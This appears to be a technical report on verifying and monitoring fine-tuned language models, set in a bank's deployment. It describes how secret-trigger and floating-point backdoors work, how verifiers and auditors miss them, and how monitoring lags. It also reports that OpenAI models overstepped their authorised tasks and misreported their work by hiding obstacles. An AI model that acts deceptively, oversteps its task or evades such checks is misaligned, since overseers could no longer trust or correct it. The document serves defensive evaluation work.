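Faults in the attacker's software cause the opposite error if the test counts them as successful defences. *AgentRedBench* had up to 14 such faults per model in 215 scenarios. It says in one place that they were left out of the total and in another that they were counted as failed attacks. This choice alone could change a rate by up to six percentage points.

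### Measuring robustness to random changes

Attack tests look for the worst case. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, instead estimate what share of random small changes leaves a classifier's label unchanged. Their framework, RoMA, needs only the classifier's scores, so it works without access to the weights. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Generate up to 1,000 random variants, for example by replacing words with similar ones.
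2. Run the classifier on each variant and record the score of the second-placed label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and test again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often the second label would overtake the first.

With two labels, the change happens at a score of 0.5. If the second label's scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the estimated share of variants that keep their label is

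$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5 - \mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $s = 0.1$, about three variants in 100,000 would change the label, which is too rare to see in a sample of 1,000. The method can therefore estimate rarer failures than simple counting can, provided that the scores follow the curve even at its far end.

Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, a formal verification method that calculates the same share exactly. On the six networks where Exact Count finished within 24 hours, the two results differed by at most one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took between 4 and 62 minutes and was faster on two of the six. Exact Count didn't finish on six other networks, so there are no exact results to compare with RoMA's estimates for those.

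This evidence is encouraging but limited. The networks were tiny, and none was a language model. They also failed often, on 11% to 95% of the variants. An error of one percentage point matters little at those rates, but it would make the estimate useless for a claim about a failure rate of one in a million.

Levy and colleagues then applied RoMA to two versions of a 110-million-parameter BERT model fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. When words were replaced with similar ones, the versions kept the right label for 97.2% and 96.6% of the variants. The scores followed a bell curve for only 82% and 75% of the sentences.

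For typing errors, the scores failed the bell-curve test altogether. But a sentence has few enough possible single-character errors that Levy and colleagues could check them all. The exact results were 94.6% and 93.8%, and the sample estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of these.

The bank could do the same with its guard. A message of 100 letters has 2,500 versions with one letter replaced. If the guard gives all of them the same label, this proves that replacing any one letter in that message won't change the label. RoMA's averages don't give that assurance against an attacker. With two letters replaced, there are already about 3 million versions to check.

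### Auditing the training data and the model

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have to consider that some customers will have bad intentions. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) presents an automated auditor, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) with access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can read and summarise the data, query both models, write code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which it can adapt to test for a suspected problem. It then gives the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

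Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, all made from OpenAI models. Each example in the malicious datasets looked harmless on its own, so ordinary content filters let them through. Each model was audited 20 times, for a total of 260 audits. When a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, the auditor flagged 90 of the 160 audits of malicious models (56.2%), with a false-positive rate of 1%.

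The false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five different models. Even if those audits were independent, the true rate could be nearly 5%. The detection rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2% when Egler and colleagues set the threshold to allow no false alarms. They also tried nine combinations of tools on the same models, and 56.2% was the best result at a 1% false-positive rate, so the auditor may do somewhat worse on new cases.

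Access to the training data made a large difference. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| What the auditor could use | Malicious audits caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Combining audits also helped. Egler and colleagues gave the reports of ten auditors to an eleventh, which could investigate further. When the auditors could only inspect the training data and question the models, this method caught 49.4% of the malicious cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor.

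Because the auditor misses some malicious models, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model is benign. If one fine-tune in ten is malicious, a model that passes still has about a 4.7% chance of being malicious, according to the formula for failed searches, adjusted for the occasional false alarm. An attacker who can submit three attempts would get at least one through 82% of the time, if the audits were independent. Egler and colleagues don't consider the auditor ready for production.

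Some of the high scores for harmless models were justified, because the auditor sometimes noticed that refusals had weakened after training on Alpaca or on a language with little available text. A company looking for malicious customers would count these as false alarms, but they may be the most useful findings for the bank, which wants to know whether its model has become less safe for any reason. The bank could reasonably set a lower threshold and have people review more cases.

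### Behaviour that depends on a secret trigger

Fine-tuning can make a model behave normally unless its input contains a secret trigger, such as a phrase that only the attacker knows. In the ideal case, if $f$ is a safe model, $g$ a harmful one and $t$ the trigger, the fine-tuned model is

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } t \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On any set of prompts without $t$, this model behaves exactly like the safe one, so more such prompts, more seeds or a better judge can't reveal the difference. Guessing the trigger is impractical. If it consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{20}$ possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 3 million years. Adaptive attacks can do better than guessing when a near miss slightly changes the model's answer, but if the trigger is well hidden,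 near misses may not change the answer at all.

Egler and colleagues included a model with a trigger phrase in their test set. The auditor could find the phrase because it appeared in the training data, and could then add it to its test questions. They expect that the auditor might miss a trigger that depends on the meaning of a request instead of a fixed phrase.

The bank can read its own fine-tuning data, but usually not the data used to train the base model it downloaded. Egler and colleagues assumed that the base model was harmless. If the trigger was already in the base model, comparing it with the fine-tuned model may reveal nothing, because both would respond to the trigger in the same way.

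Testers can learn more with access to the weights, because the weights must encode any hidden behaviour even when no test prompt triggers it. Testers can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, and such attacks defeated nearly every non-random defence in the worst-case tests described earlier. They can also compare the internal activations of the fine-tuned and base models, or train simple classifiers to detect suspicious internal activity. Egler and colleagues suggest adding both methods to their auditor but did not test them.

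These methods are also searches, so finding nothing doesn't rule out a trigger. Ruling one out would require a proof covering every input that might contain it, and no current verifier can produce such a proof for a model with 8 billion parameters.

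## Is the model that was checked the model that runs in production?

The model that runs in production is usually not exactly the one that was checked. The bank tests a checkpoint on a research machine, perhaps one prompt at a time. The live service may run merged and compressed weights on other chips, answer many customers at once, and add a system prompt and retrieved documents to every message. The table shows how much of the evidence carries over after each change.

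| Change | Proof about the guard | Measured rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the adapter into the weights | Repeat on the merged weights | Probably similar, but check |
| Quantisation | Repeat, or transfer as described below | Measure again |
| Other software, chip or batch size | Holds only if it allows for rounding | Probably similar, but check |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Holds, because the guard doesn't sample | Measure again |
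| System prompt, retrieved documents, tools | Holds, but only for text the guard reads | Measure again |
| Extra filter that can only block answers | Holds | The upper limit still holds |
| Retraining | Repeat | Measure again |

A blocking filter is easy to assess because it can only replace answers with a fixed refusal, so it may add needless refusals but not harmful answers. An attack that worked in testing may fail after this or another production change, but the weakness may remain because a slightly different attack could still succeed.

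### Merging and compressing the weights

With a separate adapter, the program computes $W_0h + B(Ah)$. After merging, it computes $(W_0 + BA)h$. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but computers store weights with a limited number of digits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If the adapter changes a weight of that size by 0.00005, merging rounds the change away, and a change of 0.00007 becomes 0.00012. Over thousands of weights, these rounding errors partly cancel.

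Quantisation is much coarser. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If these are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.0067, over 100 times the adapter's change in the example. Practical methods reduce this error by scaling small groups of weights separately, but they may still move some weights further than fine-tuning did. This could undo some of the effect of safety training, so the bank should run its attack tests on the quantised model.

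*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often 8-bit quantisation changes the label an image classifier gives to a noisy image. The upper limits averaged 0.9% for a network with 110 layers and 0.6% for one with 50. If quantisation changed the label from the bank's guard 0.6% of the time, the guard would treat 6,000 messages a day differently.

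A smoothing certificate can survive such a change. Suppose the old and new models disagree on at most a share $\zeta$ of the random copies of a message. The share of copies that the new model flags is then at least

$$g_{\text{new}}(x) \ge g_{\text{old}}(x) - \zeta$$

The earlier detector hides 10% of the tokens and raises an alarm if the model flags at least 0.0046% of the copies. If the old model flags 99.5% of the copies of a harmful message, the overlap argument certifies two substitutions. With $\zeta = 0.6\%$, the guaranteed share falls to 98.9%, which is enough to certify only one substitution.

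To estimate $\zeta$, the bank runs the new model on copies that the old model has already labelled. This takes fewer samples than a fresh certificate because disagreements are rare, and a small share takes fewer samples to estimate precisely than a share near a half. Ugare and colleagues certified quantised and pruned image models up to 4.1 times as fast this way. The probabilities of error in the old certificate and in the estimate of $\zeta$ add up.

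### Why rounding can break a proof

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,217 has one binary digit too many and rounds to 16,777,216:

| Sum, from left to right | 32-bit result | 64-bit result |
|---|---|---|
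| 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rounding differences in a network are usually tiny, but they matter when the proved margin is also tiny. If the verifier proves that the right label wins by at least 0.0000001 and rounding shifts the scores by 0.000001, the network in production can still give the wrong label.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that the running network misclassified even though a verifier had certified that it would not. They dimmed an image until an exact verifier could only just certify it. They then took the worst image in the perturbation set and repeatedly changed its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, looking for a version that the running network misclassified. This worked in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images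 from each of two datasets and five ways of running the same small network. Half of the attempts succeeded on the implementation with the largest rounding errors, compared with about a fifth on the others. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations around ordinary, undimmed test images.

Loose bounds give some accidental protection. A verifier based on linear relaxation certified 29 of the 32 original images from one dataset but none of the dimmed ones. However, when Jia and Rinard also designed the network, they fooled this verifier on all five implementations. They warn that certifying a slightly larger perturbation set doesn't solve the problem in general, because an attacker can build a network that magnifies the rounding error.

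### A trigger in the machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used the sum above to build a hidden trigger that depends on the computer running the model, unlike the secret phrases discussed earlier. They added a few units to a small classifier of handwritten digits. One unit computes a sum whose result depends on precision or on the order of addition, and the others use that result to switch the network between normal and wrong answers.

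Three order-sensitive networks ran in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes. With one library on a graphics card, the first network classified 0.11% of test images correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. With the other library on an ordinary processor, this pattern reversed. The second network failed in one environment, and the third did not fail in any.

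They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks and on others triggered by precision. Every configuration detected the trigger in the first network, and four detected it in the second. None detected it in the third or the precision-based networks. The third trigger never fired in the tests, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still find it, because nobody can easily list every order that a complex system might use.

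These networks were built to fail, so the results don't show how often an ordinary model would. The results matter most to a bank that accepts weights from an untrusted supplier, since a valid proof about the real-number model could miss a flaw the supplier planted.

A proof can cover a service that always adds in the same order with the same precision and rounding, provided the verifier models that arithmetic exactly. For a single sum, a simple safety margin covers every order of addition. For example, the last layer of a guard with 4,096 coordinates computes $w \cdot h + b$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about 0.00024 times the sum of the absolute values of the terms. If that sum never exceeds 50, a margin of about 0.012 is enough. If all the additions were in bfloat16, the same formula would give no useful limit.

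### One prompt, several answers

Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, the answer to a prompt can depend on how busy the service is. This is because the server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers.

Such a difference matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose "Sorry" has a score of 12.34 and "Sure" has 12.33. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers in this range are 0.0625 apart, so a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. If the pick changes at one token in 1,000, about 18% of 200-token answers will differ. Most of these differences will be harmless changes of wording.

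A single refusal at temperature 0 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially if the tester ran one prompt at a time. The bank can allow for this by repeating the prompts on the production server under a realistic load, so that its estimate includes the variation customers will see.

### Reusing a proof after retraining

Next month the weights change again, or the provider retires the base model and the bank has to switch to a new one. An exact verifier would normally have to start from scratch. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) describes a method that reuses part of the earlier verification instead.

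When an exact verifier splits a problem by fixing ReLU units as on or off, the resulting tree of cases shows which splits were useful. To check an updated network, the verifier starts from the old tree without its least useful branches and checks each remaining case with the new weights. A poor starting tree slows the check but can't produce a false proof, because the verifier doesn't reuse any of the old conclusions.

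In the most successful case, the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28 and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On average, the method was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons.

The gain depends on how much the weights change. Reusing the tree made verification of the five image classifiers 1.9 to 4.4 times faster after 16-bit quantisation, and 1.3 to 2.0 times faster after 8-bit quantisation. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 10%, reusing the tree was slower than starting afresh for four of the five classifiers. They name fine-tuning as a use for the method, but these experiments tested only quantisation and random changes.

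Verifiers that compute bounds layer by layer can also reuse work by storing a template, which is a region at an intermediate layer from which they have already proved the rest of the network safe. If a new input's region at that layer fits inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. If the template comes after the third of seven layers and half of the inputs' regions fit inside it, this saves at most 29% of the work.

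Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that sharing a proof between inputs often isn't possible. A template has to be large enough to contain many inputs' regions, but every ReLU unit that can be either on or off in any of those regions loosens the template's bounds. In networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, the share of inputs that fitted a template varied widely. Their method chooses where to place templates and uses none if they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the older template method. Retraining changes the later layers, so the verifier would also have to prove the template again.

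None of this gives the bank a proof for its support model, because there is no earlier proof to reuse.

### Proving that only a little changed

If proving behaviour is too hard, one can try to prove something about the weights. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes the bank's model and won't reveal the new weights. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose that the contractor publish a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then prove that the change $\Delta$ obeys an agreed limit. The limit can apply to the overall size of the change, its rank, or the number of changed weights:

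$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_F \le \epsilon, \qquad \text{rank}(\Delta) \le r, \qquad \lVert \Delta \rVert_0 \le k$$

The rank limit suits LoRA. The proof treats the entries of $\Delta$ as the coefficients of a polynomial in two variables. If the rank is at most $r$, this polynomial is a sum of $r$ products, each of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$:

$$P_\Delta(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(x)\, g_k(y)$$

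The contractor commits to all these functions, and the bank checks the equation at a random point. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a false claim passes with probability below $2^{-243}$.

Shang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters after fine-tuning it with rank-8 adapters. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce, 10 milliseconds to check and 1.7 megabytes to store, compared with 216 megabytes for the raw changes. At the same rate per parameter, a proof for a model the size of the bank's would take about seven hours to produce on one processor core. However, the prototype simulates some of the cryptography, so a real system could take much longer.

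The check on the overall size of the change seems much weaker than reported. It adds up all the weight changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this 40 times, and requires every total to stay below a threshold. By the paper's formula, with its chosen error level of 0.5%, the threshold is 4.4 times the permitted size $\epsilon$. An update of size $1.5\epsilon$ would push at least one of the 40 totals over this threshold only about 13% of the time, yet the paper reports catching 498 of 500 such updates. With that threshold, the test would reliably catch only updates of nearly three times the permitted size or more.

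Rounding in production also complicates the rank check. If the contractor merges the adapter and rounds the result to 16 bits, every entry gets its own small error, and the change in the weights almost certainly no longer has rank 8. The proof would have to cover the weights before rounding, which aren't the ones in the live service.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) aim to prove that a released model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a dataset the trainer has committed to. Such a proof could reveal an undeclared dataset, but declared, harmless data can also weaken refusals, as the 100 ordinary examples described earlier did.

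A bank that fine-tunes its own model has the simpler task of confirming that the file on the server is the file it tested. It can do this by comparing the files' hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. It should record the adapter, software version and settings in the same way.

### Does a small change in the weights mean a small change in behaviour?

Only in special cases. One is a change to the last layer alone. If the weights $w$ of a guard's last layer change by $\Delta w$, the score before the final curve changes by

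$$|\Delta w \cdot h| \le \lVert \Delta w \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert$$

If every representation in a certified box has length at most 50 and the proved margin is 0.5, the proof still holds after any change to $w$ of length up to 0.01. Ugare and colleagues prove a similar result for reusing a whole tree of cases. But an adapter in the earlier layers also changes the representations $h$, so this argument doesn't cover it.

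For a whole network, one can multiply the size of the weight change by a constant $L$ that limits how fast the output can change:

$$\lVert f(x; W^*) - f(x; W_0) \rVert \le L\,\epsilon$$

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious. If $L$ is 1,000 and $\epsilon$ is 3, it allows the scores to move by 3,000, but a shift of less than 1 may be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. They state that their system limits how the weights change, not how the model behaves.

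The earlier results of Guo and colleagues also count against relying on rank. Their rank-32 adapter left refusals intact after training on 100 Alpaca examples but weakened them badly after 5,000, and both versions would pass the same rank check. The size of the weight change is also an unreliable guide. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models whose weights had moved similar distances from their starting values could differ greatly in how well they kept their broader abilities.

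A large change to the weights can also be harmless. Reordering the units in a layer, along with the matching weights in the next, can change the weights a great deal, but the model still computes the same function, apart from rounding. A limit on how much the weights may change is useful for detecting undeclared edits, but it can't replace a test of the new model's behaviour.

### When the requests change

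The evidence from checking a model can go out of date even if the weights stay the same. A language model's input includes the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the earlier conversation, as well as the customer's latest message. Changing one sentence of the system prompt therefore changes every input. BEAVER's bounds, for example, apply to one exact prompt and would have to be recomputed.

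Retrieved documents and tool results also bypass the bank's guard, which screens only incoming messages. A proof that the guard catches every listed insult doesn't cover an instruction hidden in an attached invoice. The bank could use the guard to screen this text too, but would then need to measure the guard's errors on invoices and web pages as well as on customers' messages.

Customers also change what they ask. If requests of type $j$ make up a share $s_j$ of the traffic and have a harm rate $p_j$, the overall rate is

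$$p = \sum_j s_j\, p_j$$

Suppose questions about card fraud have a harm rate of one in 1,000, and all others one in a million. If a wave of scams raises fraud questions from 0.01% to 1% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.1 to 11 in a million, although the model hasn't changed. If the bank has measured the harm rate for each type of question separately, it can calculate the new overall rate from each type's new share of traffic, but it can't account this way for types it has never tested.

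Long conversations add another kind of change because the model's own answers become part of its next input. A customer can build on a partial answer, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely, so the chances of a harmful answer aren't independent. If they were independent, and each answer had a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 answers would have about a 0.2% chance of containing a harmful one. Because they aren't, the bank should sample whole conversations and count how many contain a harmful answer.

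When the model can use tools, the judge also has to check what the model does. The model could give a polite, harmless-looking answer while transferring money to the wrong account. Some actions can't be reversed, so the bank needs to check those before they happen rather than review the logs afterwards.

### What monitoring can detect, and how late

Suppose a bad update raises the harm rate to one in 10,000, or 100 harmful answers a day. The bank's judge catches 65% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The table shows how long the bank would wait for a 95% chance of flagging at least one harmful answer.

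| Answers checked per day | Correct flags per day | False alarms per day | Waiting time | Harmful answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 46 days | 4,600 |
| 100,000 | 6.5 | 10 | 11 hours | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 65 | 100 | 1 hour | 5 |

With 1,000 checks a day, the bank would probably retrain the model before it noticed the problem. It would notice much sooner if it checked every answer, but someone would have to read about 165 flagged answers a day to find the 65 that matter. If nobody reads them, the bank has to wait for an unusual rise in the total number of flags. That would take several hours with a million checks a day, about two days with 100,000, and several months with 1,000.

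These times assume the judge's accuracy stays the same. If a change in style makes the judge miss more, the number of flags could even fall. Monitoring is also a poor defence against an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, because the bank may detect that answer only after the attacker has it.

The bank can detect many technical faults sooner by sending a fixed set of test prompts to the live service every day. Suppose the model refused 294 of 300 harmful requests at release. If the server loads the wrong adapter or loses the system prompt and refusals fall to 240, a single run will show the drop. The bank should compare the number of refusals rather than the exact wording, which can change with server load. A fixed set can't detect changes in what customers ask, so the bank also needs to track the mix of requests and send unfamiliar ones to people for review.

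## Who checks a fine-tuned model before release, and what decides?

Who checks a fine-tuned model depends mainly on where the fine-tuning happens. OpenAI and Microsoft fine-tune models for customers on their own servers, test each result automatically, and won't run a model that fails. A bank that downloads open weights and trains them itself gets no such test, so it has to build its own release gate, a check with a stated threshold that a model must pass before it goes into service.

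### The automatic gates at OpenAI and Microsoft

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests the new model after every training job in 13 categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm, sensitive data and help with illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in any one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

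Because each category has its own threshold, a model that does badly in one can't pass on a good average. But "illicit" is a broad category that includes shoplifting and presumably bank fraud. In the study by Qi and colleagues, fraud was among the topics where fine-tuning did the most damage. A model could lose many of its refusals on fraud and still pass if it kept refusing other illicit requests.

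Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, adds a check before training. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service screens the training data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and fails the job if it finds any above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and checks them for the same four kinds of harm. It then marks the model as deployable or not deployable and stores only that verdict. The guide dates from the time of GPT-4o, but in April 2026 Microsoft still described checks on both training data and outputs, with preset thresholds that customers can't change.

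Screening the data can't catch harmless examples like those that weakened refusals in the earlier experiments. The test after training is more useful, but its four categories don't include fraud, so a model that helped someone get into a relative's account might pass.

Neither company's guide gives the number of test prompts, the thresholds or the error rates. These details matter. If, for example, a category passes when at most 5% of the answers are harmful, a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time would pass 39% of the time with 20 prompts, but only 6% with 100. With 20 prompts and three independent attempts, it would pass at least once 77% of the time. Microsoft invites customers to revise their data and resubmit, and doesn't charge for training runs that fail the check.

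A good model can also fail by chance. If a good model had a 1% chance of failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories, independently of the others, the gate would block about 12% of good models.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had passed the safety checks, but a later model trained on the same data with the same seed and settings had failed them. The data consisted of questions about analysing data and plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests a fault in the service. This is a single unverified account, and the two models may also have differed slightly. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the same seed and settings can occasionally produce different results on Azure.

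Even if the gate were reliable, the customer would still have to decide whether to release the model, and both companies tell customers to run their own tests. On Azure, an employee with the "User" role can train a model, but only an "Owner" can deploy it, so the bank can give the two jobs to different people. Azure can also deploy OpenAI models automatically as soon as training succeeds. The bank should leave this option off, or at least send none of its own customers to the new model until it has finished its tests.

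Some providers keep checking after release. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends requests classified as high-risk, OpenAI warns it and can later cut off its access. A business can attach an anonymous identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. For a bank, this would be worth setting up before launch, because a few abusive customers could otherwise put the service at risk for everyone.

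### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July, it also excluded organisations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It plans to stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027.

Fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, but for most customers that is soon. The three models OpenAI's guide lists for supervised fine-tuning are GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of nano. In October, OpenAI announced that the other two would shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last date for new training jobs. That gave customers three months' notice,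 although OpenAI normally promises at least six for generally available models, which these two appear to be.

OpenAI is also closing Evals, its hosted tool for testing models. It planned to make existing tests read-only on 31 October 2026 and to shut the tool down on 30 November. It recommends moving to Promptfoo, another testing tool. A bank that kept its test results only in Evals would lose the evidence for its earlier releases, so it should keep its own copies of the prompts, answers and verdicts.

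Microsoft is giving its customers longer to run their fine-tuned models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, gives 31 March 2027 as the end date for running fine-tuned versions of these two models. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models can run for a year after Microsoft stops training them.

Whichever company supplies the base model decides when the bank has to change it and repeat its tests. If the bank runs open weights on its own servers, it can keep the same base model for as long as it wants, but it has to do all the testing.

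### Open-weight models and the customer's own tests

A hosted fine-tuning service for open-weight models doesn't necessarily include a safety gate. Azure can fine-tune several such models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-32B, but Microsoft describes its gate only for OpenAI models. Microsoft also says it hasn't evaluated models that Azure customers take from outside collections such as Hugging Face. It advises customers to test every model themselves, including those Microsoft has evaluated.

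Microsoft offers an automated testing tool in which one version of GPT-4o attacks the customer's application and another rates the answers. The tool covers more than the fine-tuning gate, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. It reports a defect rate, which is the share of answers above a severity threshold that the customer can adjust.

Microsoft checked the judge by comparing its ratings with people's on 500 English texts for each type of harm, using a severity scale from 0 to 7. Microsoft reports high agreement for sexual and self-harm content and lower agreement for violence and hate, but gives no percentages. In the loosest comparison, ratings up to two levels apart counted as a match. Two ratings picked at random from the scale would match by this standard 53% of the time, so even a fairly high match rate could be weak evidence.

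The people and the judge also worked from somewhat different guidelines, and each text contained only one exchange. Microsoft recommends human review of the results and doesn't consider the tool a replacement for attack tests designed for the customer's own application. The bank would need its own attack tests, because the tool doesn't measure account takeover or bad financial advice.

Fine-tuning can also make a model repeat its training data. Microsoft makes customers responsible for removing personal information from that data before training. If the bank trains on old support conversations, it should remove names and account numbers, then test whether the model can produce any it missed.

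### How OpenAI stopped one release and allowed the next

AI laboratories face a similar decision when they train their own models further, and they mostly judge the results themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was less lazy, among other improvements, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task or on telling users what it had done.

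Much of the evidence came from comparing the new model with the previous version. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the new model did worse on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. A bank can make the same kind of comparison without knowing exactly how often its model fails in real use.

OpenAI kept the base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause of the deception and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

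The replacement had known weaknesses too. According to OpenAI's test report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was similar to the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This sounds like one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The quoted summary gives no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault had shrunk or OpenAI had weighed it differently. OpenAI also found the new model easier to jailbreak and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

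A model can meet a capability threshold and still be released. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it applied stronger safeguards and released the model. A release check for a fine-tuned support model, by contrast, would mostly test whether the model behaves acceptably, and if it fails, the natural response is to keep the current version in service.

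Outside testers sometimes check a model before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the original GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. In simulated exercises, the model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so these figures don't show how often the released system would do the same.

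In the published accounts, OpenAI used test scores and people's judgement about which failures were tolerable to make its decisions about these models. Neither those decisions nor the two automatic gates relied on a formal certificate.

### What the law and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness mainly of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, perform consistently throughout their life, and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, their developers must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

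The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for a given system. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A statistical estimate or an attack test with a fixed pass mark could meet that description, and the Act doesn't require a proof.

The bank's support model is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the bank used it to assess customers' creditworthiness, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Even then, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check the model before release. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

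The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank would usually be the provider of its own support system. Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider of someone else's system by putting its name on a high-risk system, modifying one substantially, or putting a system that wasn't high-risk to a high-risk use. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's purpose. A bank that retrains a credit model every month should therefore describe the retraining and its limits in the original assessment.

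Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the bank would have to fine-tune it on roughly 5 trillion to cross that threshold, whereas a million support conversations of 1,000 tokens each total one billion.

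International standards discuss formal methods more directly. The first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a companion document on generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary too. They recommend that organisations test a system's reliability, safety and security, document the limits of the tests, decide whether to deploy it, and have a way to switch it off. They do not require formal proof either.

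### The bank's claims and the evidence for them

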